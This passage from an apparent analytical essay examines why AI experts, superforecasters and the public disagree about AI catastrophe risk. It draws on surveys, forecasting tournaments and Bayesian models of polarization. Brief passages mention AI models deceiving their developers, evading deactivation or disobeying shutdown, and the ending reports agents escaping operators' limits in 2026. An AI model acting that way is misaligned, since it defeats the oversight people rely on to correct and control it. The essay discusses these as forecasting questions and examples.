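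Comparing people who build AI systems with outside evaluators would test for the opposite bias, too much confidence. Field's 14 industry respondents were, if anything, slightly less confident about the off switch than the academics, but that is too few people to draw a conclusion from, and the two groups know different things. A fairer comparison would give builders and evaluators the same access to one system and ask both to forecast results they can soon check, such as whether it will escape from a particular sandbox within a month. If, over many such tests, the builders expected fewer escapes than happened and the evaluators didn't, the builders' confidence would be a mistake, not just a result of knowing more. These tests would at least check experts' beliefs about control against actual outcomes, though good forecasts about sandboxes wouldn't guarantee good judgment about superintelligence.

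## What do surveys show about control, dread and public views of AI?

If dread raises estimates of AI risk, the effect should be easier to find among the public than among experts. The public likes AI less, and most people have no method for estimating the probability of a disaster, so they may rely more on how they feel. Yet in a 2026 forecasting panel, members of the public put the chance of a serious AI accident much lower than experts did. People who feel less control over AI tend to feel more threatened by it, but the studies that measured control mostly asked about jobs and daily life.

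### Experts and the German public on 71 scenarios

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) applied the psychometric paradigm to AI. It compared the views of 119 academic AI experts with those of 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant saw 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do within ten years. They rated how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. Each rating used a six-point scale from −100 to +100 in equal steps. A journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, was published in April 2026.

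On average, the experts considered the scenarios likelier than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Neither group liked them much overall, but the experts were less negative (−4 against −20). The averages for individual scenarios varied a great deal:

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
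|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| learns faster than humans | 42 | 61 | 9 | 35 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| administers justice | −6 | −29 | 40 | 65 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| improves our health | 69 | 20 | −19 | 5 |

Loss of control and the destruction of humanity are exceptions to the general pattern, because the public thought both were more likely than the experts did. The two groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would become uncontrollable. They disliked the idea about equally, rating it −51 (experts) and −46 (public) on the scale from bad to good.

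These comparisons are rough. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their averages could easily be off by 25 points, though the 42-point gap on control is probably too large to be due to chance. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and by emailing AI authors, and 62 of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as only basic or well-informed. The experts were also younger than the public sample, and 78% were men, so some of the differences may not be due to expertise.

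Part of the gap between the public's and the experts' likelihood ratings for the two frightening scenarios may have a cause other than dread. The public's ratings varied less from scenario to scenario, so they would tend to be higher than the experts' wherever the experts thought something very unlikely. A straight line fitted to the 71 pairs of averages allows for this. The public's rating for uncontrollable AI is still about 33 points above the line, and its rating for the destruction of humanity is 23 points above.

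Four other scenarios were even further above the line: AI making people lonely, learning faster than humans, driving cars and writing scientific articles. The public rated all four close to average for risk. Some scenarios it considered much riskier fell below the line, including AI administering justice (24 points below) and AI deciding about our death (11 points below). Across all 71 scenarios, the correlation between the public's ratings of risk and likelihood was 0.15, too weak to distinguish from zero. Dread is therefore a poor general explanation of which scenarios the public expected.

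Careless answers may explain part of the result for extinction. Almost anyone who took the question seriously would call the destruction of humanity very bad, but the public's average on that scale was only −43, compared with −81 for the experts. The public rated misuse by criminals as worse, at −66. Random answers average zero, so if slightly under half of the public had answered at random and the rest had agreed with the experts, the average would have been about −43. The public's likelihood rating would then have been about −41, compared with the experts' −76. This would account for more than half of the gap between the experts' rating and the public's actual rating of −20, although Brauner and colleagues had already removed people who failed an attention check.

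### How much weight does each group give to risk?

Brauner and colleagues also examined how perceived risk and usefulness predict whether people consider AI good or bad. Usefulness had about twice the weight of risk among the public (0.70 against −0.36) and about three times the weight among experts (0.62 against −0.20). Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more than the public does.

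That conclusion depends on whether one compares people or scenarios. The figures above compare people's overall views of AI. An appendix repeats the analysis across scenarios, to explain why a group considers some better than others, and there the weight on risk is almost identical (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public). Experts seem to count a scenario's risk against it about as much as the public does. But an expert who sees unusually high risk in AI doesn't come to dislike it as much as a worried member of the public does.

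The public's answers also fit the affect heuristic better than the experts' do. Members of the public who thought AI was riskier tended to think it was less useful, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. A general feeling about AI could produce that pattern, but so could a belief that dangerous systems are rarely worth having.

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI rated the scenarios as slightly more likely (a correlation of 0.21), and so did those who saw more benefit (0.14). Believing that AI will be powerful could explain both results, since it makes both dangers and benefits seem more likely.

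### Lower expectations of harm and of benefit

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts also forecast global catastrophes, includes superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's April and May 2026 survey, which covered AI's impact. The next survey, in May and June, included the question about a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage).

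| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of a major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median year when AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Average expected impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The public was the least optimistic group about AI (second row) but gave the lowest probability that it will cause a major accident (first row). Superforecasters were the most confident that AI will do good overall, and also gave the highest probability of a major accident. These results are the opposite of what a simple account of dread predicts, which is that people who feel worse about AI give higher probabilities of harm.

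The last two rows suggest a better explanation, which is that the public expects less from AI than experts do. The impact scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts expected AI to matter about as much as electricity, while the public's average was closer to credit cards. The public also expected AI to take longer to complete long software tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters thought harm events would most often come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Both become more likely as AI grows more capable and more widely used, so a person who expects less from AI has good reason to expect fewer such events as well as fewer benefits.

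A person can consistently expect both a major accident and a good outcome overall. Electricity, for example, has killed far more than 50 people, but few would give it up. While 73% of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, almost the same as the public's 67%.

These results don't rule out a smaller effect of dread. The public might have said 25% instead of 35% if the subject frightened people less, and low expectations of AI might have hidden that effect. The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show whether the most frightened members of the public gave higher estimates than the calmest ones. The questions about harm and benefit also came from separate surveys. A fairer test would compare people who have the same expectations about AI's abilities but differ in how much it frightens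 them. The harm event is much less severe than extinction, and the public's percentages for extinction are unreliable, as the follow-up in odds showed.

### Does feeling in control make AI less threatening?

Two recent studies measured control more directly. Liang and Du (2026), in *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, analyzed questionnaires from 548 humanities and social science students in China. Students who felt more in control perceived less threat from AI. Perceived control also statistically linked perceived threat to five other measures: anxiety about AI, confidence in using it, experience with it, belief that abilities can grow, and overload (having too much to do), which had the largest total effect on perceived threat.

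"Control" here meant a student's belief that they could understand, influence or adapt to the changes AI brings. "Threat" meant harm to their own prospects, such as fewer jobs or less valuable skills. Answers about the two overlap, like those in the nuclear waste survey, so a link between them is unsurprising. The link doesn't show whether a student who feels in control would also give a lower p(doom), since being able to adapt to changes in study or work offers no protection from a hostile superintelligence.

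In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) studied why people believe conspiracy theories about AI, for example that governments use it to monitor everyone or that AI secretly aims to control humanity. In their first study, 300 people rated AI's autonomy (how far it can operate without human help) and how threatened, powerless and out of control it made them feel. People who saw AI as more autonomous believed more of the conspiracy theories, with a correlation of 0.32.

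The researchers then tested which feelings might explain that link. When they analyzed the feelings together, perceived threat to society accounted for about a third of the link and lack of control for about a tenth. Powerlessness made no clear contribution, but it overlapped so heavily with the other feelings that the test could easily have missed an effect. Few participants felt much loss of control. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 1.99 for lack of control and 1.98 for powerlessness, compared with 2.82 for threat to society.

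### What mediation can show

Both studies used mediation analysis, which divides a relationship into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't. The part that runs through the third variable is the product of two numbers. In Zhao and colleagues' data, these are how strongly perceived autonomy predicts lack of control and how strongly lack of control predicts conspiracy beliefs among people who consider AI equally autonomous.

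When researchers measure everything at the same time, the method can't establish the order of events. Zhao and colleagues' published correlations illustrate this. Perceived autonomy correlated at 0.16 with lack of control, and lack of control correlated at 0.54 with conspiracy beliefs. Using only these three variables, and ignoring the other feelings, one can calculate the results for two opposite stories:

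| Assumed order | Part that runs through the middle variable | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy → lack of control → conspiracy beliefs | 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Autonomy → conspiracy beliefs → lack of control | 0.32 × 0.54 = 0.17 | 0.16 |

In the first explanation, lack of control accounts for a quarter of the link between autonomy and conspiracy beliefs. In the second, conspiracy beliefs account for all of the link between autonomy and lack of control. Both are plausible, since people who think a secret group is using AI against them may well feel less in control as a result. A general tendency to worry could also raise all three ratings without any of them affecting the others.

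Mediation is also less informative when the middle variable is nearly the same as the outcome. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) asked 400 Americans how risky it is to rely on AI to drive a car and how comfortable they would be relying on it. Conservatives were somewhat less comfortable, and perceived risk appeared to explain why. But a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk went with a 0.76-standard-deviation drop in comfort, so the two questions may have measured mostly the same thing.

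Survey data of this kind can still count against an explanation. If Liang and Du had found no link between lack of control and perceived threat among the students they surveyed, it would have been hard to argue that lack of control causes the students' fears about AI. The link they did find is consistent with that explanation and with several others.

### Experiments on autonomy and headlines

Zhao and colleagues followed their survey with experiments. In two of them, with 400 people each, they described an AI system used for shopping or banking and varied how autonomous it was and how far its interests matched those of its users. Participants believed more in AI conspiracies when the system was more autonomous or its interests differed from the users'. The effects were similar when the researchers repeated the shopping experiment with 400 Americans and 397 people in China. In most cases,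 perceived threat to society again helped explain the effects.

Because the researchers chose which description each person read, these results show that perceived autonomy can affect how people judge AI. But the descriptions changed what participants knew as well as how they felt. A system that acts without instructions and doesn't share its users' interests is more dangerous, so feeling more threatened by it may be reasonable. Many AI experts who give a high p(doom) worry about the same combination. The experiments also measured agreement with conspiracy theories, not estimates of how likely a disaster is.

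Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction from AI distracts people from the problems AI already causes. In three experiments published in 2025, 10,800 people in the US and the UK read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or emphasized its benefits.

Catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, at least briefly, but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained much greater. Readers may have responded to the implication that somebody considers a catastrophe possible, rather than to dread. To separate the two, researchers would have to present the same expert's warning in calm and frightening versions, then ask readers to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

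### What national polls ask about control

American polls have asked about several kinds of control over AI, and Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* covers the personal kind. A majority said they have "little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives". The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* puts that share at 57% and reports that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their daily lives. These questions are about everyday uses of AI, such as a search engine's summaries or an employer's software. Someone could feel unable to avoid such tools and still be sure that engineers can switch them off.

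Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. But people are far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. These doubts could reflect a high p(doom), but they could also reflect worries about privacy or jobs. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

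A poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, included the clearest question about controlling AI itself. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults consider it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives a similar share for protecting American workers. The poll did not measure how likely people think humans are to lose control of AI. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control and someone who thinks control is nearly hopeless could both call it extremely important.

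Concern about extinction is also common. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. As with risk ratings, concern doesn't mean people think extinction is likely. Most people don't necessarily want AI development to end, either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow it but not stop it, and are optimistic about scientific advances.

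Polls differ on whether the public is becoming more negative about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT was released. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even as AI has advanced greatly. In June 2026 it was 52%, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had worsened after two years of improvement. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew also offers the answer "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose in June, so some people may have become more negative without changing their answer.

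Survey results for younger adults count against the idea that hands-on experience makes AI seem safer. In the February survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of people under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. If using AI creates an illusion of control that reduces worry, some other factor must outweigh that effect among young people. For example, they have longer careers ahead and may have more to lose if AI takes over their work.

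## Why do the differences persist after discussion and new evidence?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice held long discussions between the two sides of the AI risk debate, and both times they finished almost as far apart as they started. This suggests that experts don't disagree only because they have read different things. People who start from different assumptions can learn the same fact and stay just as far apart, or even move further apart, without making a mistake, so the result doesn't prove that either side was being stubborn.

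### Paid to persuade

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. But few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Some participants later suggested practical reasons for the lasting disagreement in comments on the announcement. Teams argued in written threads instead of talking. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own forecast, and that most of their teammates were anonymous usernames. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

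Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked mainly for support for what they already believed. Ideal reasoners should have moved toward each other over four months, but people who reason this way might not, especially when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between their near and distant forecasts can be explained without bias, since someone who fears machines that don't exist yet has no reason to expect anything extreme soon. Overestimating other people's worry looks more like a bias, perhaps from spending time mostly with people who agree.

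### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, and experts answering questions in their own field, were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending recent trends.

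Every group underestimated how well AI would do on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
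| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate.

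The experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favor the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But they all depend on how fast AI was improving in general, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the right factor is probably much smaller. The results are also evidence about the speed of progress, which is a separate question from whether people can control what they build.

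Short-term accuracy is therefore weak evidence of who is right about 2100. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from another survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well. This means that the two kinds of forecaster expected similar things in the short term, so the results couldn't show which kind was right about the long term. It doesn't make a 3% estimate of extinction as good as a 0.38% one. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

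### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more conversation. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with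 someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views.

They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people survive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A future in which humans lived comfortably under machine control would not count.

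| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried concerned participant. The gap between the two groups' medians had shrunk by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Some of this narrowing had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

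In a final survey, both groups described the other side's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. But the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be less likely to change their minds than most experts.

### What would change their minds?

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the two scores Rosenberg and colleagues gave each crux was its "value of information", or how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. As an example of a good crux by the study's standards, someone whose estimate is 20% might say there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that their estimate would rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7%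 if it doesn't.

A question's "value of discrimination" is how much its answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates. The question that scored highest was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organization would find that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The table shows a typical pair's answers, using the study's aliases.

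| | Chance of such a finding | Estimate now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, skeptic | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The finding would widen the gap between them from about 23 points to 30, and its absence would narrow it to 19. Using a compromise between their probabilities for the finding, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or 5%.

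Even that small convergence depends on whose probability one uses. If the chance of the finding is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the expected gap is the same as today's. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction, because anyone who expected to be less worried in 2030 should already be less worried. If the chance is 15%, the expected gap falls to about 21 points. Blake therefore expects Yael's estimate to move closer to Blake's, though Yael doesn't expect this. By the same rule, a skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%.

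For both groups, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem that satisfied careful thinkers would lower the concerned group's estimate to 2% but wouldn't change the skeptics' estimate, because they hadn't found the theoretical case for danger convincing.

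### A century or a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about a wider range of harms over a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI causing extinction, halving the world's population, or cutting average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. These are the median answers:

| When severe harm occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
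| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

In log-odds, the gap was 5.3 for existential catastrophe by 2100, 1.9 for severe harm by 2100, and only 0.4 for severe harm over a thousand years. Most of the narrowing came from counting disasters that are less final, and much of the rest from allowing more time. Some of the agreement may be shallow, because nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and an estimate of 30% may partly mean that the forecaster doesn't know.

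Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median estimate of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. The skeptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

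Dread alone doesn't explain these answers well, because it should have raised the concerned group's estimates of every bad outcome, and some were lower than the skeptics'. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% in the concerned group. If the world reaches 2100 without severe harm, the skeptics' medians imply roughly a 25% to 35% chance of severe harm over the next nine centuries, compared with 6% to 8% for the concerned group. The skeptics seem to expect a slow danger, while the concerned group seems to expect a short, very dangerous period, followed by lower risk if humanity survives it.

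The skeptics didn't think the risk was trivial. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Dread might still affect how soon people expect a disaster or how final they think it would be, since a machine that kills everyone in 2045 is more frightening than a slow decline after 2200. The study didn't measure fear, so it can't rule out this effect.

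### Who has to prove what?

The two groups also started from different assumptions about what normally happens. The skeptics assumed that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group pointed out that humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. They thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out this last point when listing the other side's best arguments.

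Each side thinks the burden of proof is on the other. One reader argued that skeptics can point to history, in which no technology has killed everyone, while worried people need a long theoretical argument to explain why the future will be different. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them.

People who start with different estimates can keep disagreeing even when they agree about every new piece of evidence. Suppose a typical member of each group learns something that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The concerned person goes from 20% to 71%, and the skeptic from 0.12% to 1.2%. Both have updated equally, so the gap between them is unchanged in log-odds, but it has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. Equally strong reassuring evidence would instead take them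 to 2.4% and 0.012%, and they would almost seem to agree. Evidence strong enough to bring the skeptic up to 20% would put the concerned person at 98%.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues that people generally respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. If AI experts do too, their disagreement could last for years without anyone ignoring the evidence.

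### How one test can push people apart

People sometimes move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. In a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a breakdown that operators had safely contained. The supporters became more confident that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents became more confident that it isn't.

When people see the same evidence and move further apart, psychologists have often treated this as proof of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that it need not be. If people agree on how likely the evidence is under each of two hypotheses, and nothing else matters, they must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions when the meaning of the evidence depends on a third fact they disagree about. In one of the paper's examples,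 two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better.

An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. Before release, a test catches a model deceiving its developers. Ana and Ben both want to know whether AI will be hard to control, and they agree on the chance of such a catch in each of four possible worlds:

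| | Tests reveal most problems | Tests miss most problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be hard to control | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| AI won't be hard to control | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Catching a model being deceptive is mildly reassuring if the tests are good, because models that are easy to control are probably worse at hiding deception than models that are hard to control. But if the tests are poor, the same result is alarming, because they would rarely catch a deceptive model unless deception were common.

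Ana is 90% sure that tests reveal most problems and gives a 30% chance that AI will be hard to control. She treats these as independent questions. For her, the chance of the catch is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 if AI will be hard to control, and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 if it won't. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is

(0.3 × 0.33) / (0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.56) = 0.099 / 0.491, or about 20%.

Ben gives only a 10% chance that tests reveal most problems, and a 60% chance that AI will be hard to control. For him, the chance of a catch is 0.57 if AI is hard to control and 0.24 if it isn't, so his estimate rises to 0.342 / 0.438, or about 78%. The two estimates were 30 points apart before the test and are 58 points apart after it, though both people applied the same rule to the same table.

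In the original numbers, poor tests catch a hard-to-control model more often than good tests do, which may seem odd. Halving both numbers in the right-hand column fixes this and barely changes the result, with Ana at 19% and Ben at 75%. The disagreement also depends on what the test finds. If it had caught nothing, the original numbers would have moved Ana up to 39% and Ben down to 46%.

More catches of this kind wouldn't quickly settle the disagreement, because the first one barely changes how much Ana and Ben trust the tests. Ana's confidence rises from 90% to 93%, and Ben's stays near 10%. Hiding a hundred known flaws in models and counting how many the tests find would be more useful. If that convinced both that the tests are good, the catch would lower both estimates, Ana's to 18% and Ben's to 43%.

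The 2023 participants disagreed about what it would mean if METR found dangerous abilities in AI. One concerned participant, Xander, would have become more worried, because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another, Zoe, would have become slightly less worried, because it would show that evaluators were good at their job. Ten of the 22 participants would have raised their estimates of the risk of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and eight would have lowered theirs. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

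People may not usually reason this well. Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a medical puzzle with two contradictory test results. In one version, probability theory implied that people should become more certain of their first diagnosis. As predicted, more people did so in that version than in a control version. But even when the researchers reminded them that both tests couldn't be right, only 43% became more certain. Jern and colleagues also claim only that Plous's results can't show that his participants reasoned incorrectly, not that they reasoned correctly.

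### Seeing the drift coming

Ana and Ben couldn't have predicted which way the test would shift their opinions, but in real life people often can predict how their opinions will change. Someone who takes a job at an AI safety organization can guess that they will probably become more worried about AI, and someone who joins a company that sells AI products might expect the opposite. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that the usual Bayesian models, including the one Jern and colleagues used, treat such predictable shifts as irrational.

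Dorst argues that persistent differences can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, and illustrates this with a puzzle in which you try to complete a word with missing letters. If you find a word that fits, you know the puzzle has a solution. If you don't, you can't tell whether there is no solution or you missed it. Suppose half of such puzzles have a solution, and you find half of the solutions that exist. You will then be certain a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, someone who knew those odds exactly would lower their confidence that there is a solution from 50% to 33%, so their average confidence would stay at 50%. But if you don't know how good you are at finding words, you may reasonably drop only to, say, 45%. Your average confidence then rises to 59%, even though each puzzle could be expected to make you more accurate.

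Experts also differ in which flaws they notice in an argument. A worried researcher who has thought for years about how safety measures fail will find flaws in a reassuring paper more easily than in an alarming one. A skeptic who has watched many technology forecasts fail will find it easier to fault the alarming paper. Even if both are right about every flaw they find, their views will drift further apart. This explanation assumes that a rational person can be unsure whether they have responded rationally to the evidence, which the standard models don't allow. It also doesn't show how much of any real disagreement arose this way.

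### Loyalty and motive

The less charitable explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. The legal scholar Dan Kahan studied a form of it called identity-protective reasoning. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends about it can damage those friendships, so people have a reason to interpret evidence in their group's favor.

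In a 2017 paper, Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of numbers. Some were told it showed whether a skin cream helped with a rash, and others that it showed whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers usually understood the skin-cream table. When the same numbers were presented as gun data, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics. Different starting beliefs can't easily justify this difference, because the question was only what the table showed. A large replication published in 2021 found weaker evidence that skill with numbers increases this political bias.

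AI experts also have motives for holding their views. One reader of the summary of the 2023 study observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake. People whose income depends on AI have a motive to believe the risk is low. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher of bias in intelligence analysis, warns that confirmation bias acts at several stages of thinking and so compounds when the subject is complex. This would affect long arguments on both sides of the debate.

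In the 2023 study, both groups cared most about whether their own peers would change their minds, which may reflect group loyalty. But people also have good reason to listen to those whose judgment they trust. If a colleague with a good record changed their estimate, it would probably be because they had learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues consider trust in peers' judgment a more likely explanation than conformity, but couldn't separate the two.

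Kahan's method could help test whether different starting assumptions explain the disagreement. Researchers could give AI experts a table of results, labeled as either a drug trial or a test of whether AI models obey shutdown commands, and ask only what the numbers show. If worried experts and skeptics made opposite errors about the AI test but similar errors about the drug trial, different starting assumptions would poorly explain those errors.

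### Should honest people end up agreeing?

A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to imply that the differences should not persist. Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they have the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for that event. Common knowledge means that both people know these current probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

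Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each privately sees the result of a separate test that is right 80% of the time. One result is alarming and the other reassuring, so one person moves to 80% and the other to 20%. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's test result without seeing it. The two results cancel, and both people return to 50%.

The participants in the 2023 study shared their estimates and reasons for eight weeks and still disagreed, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed, most likely the common prior. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes Aumann's later description of that assumption, that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". This may be reasonable for a coin or a well-studied disease, but people have no agreed starting point for estimating what will happen when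 machines smarter than humans arrive. One person may begin with the history of technology and another with the history of extinct mammals.

The same paper argues that even a shared prior may not be enough to produce agreement, because people might not know they share it. People may also doubt that the other side is updating properly. Someone who suspects that a colleague's 60% comes partly from fear, or that another's 0.1% comes partly from stock options, will give that estimate less weight. Such suspicions can keep a disagreement going even if they are false.

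### Did the events of 2026 change anyone's mind?

Neither Yann LeCun nor Roman Yampolskiy changed his mind after AI agents escaped their operators' limits in 2026. Like Ana and Ben in the example, they disagree more about what the failures mean than about what happened.

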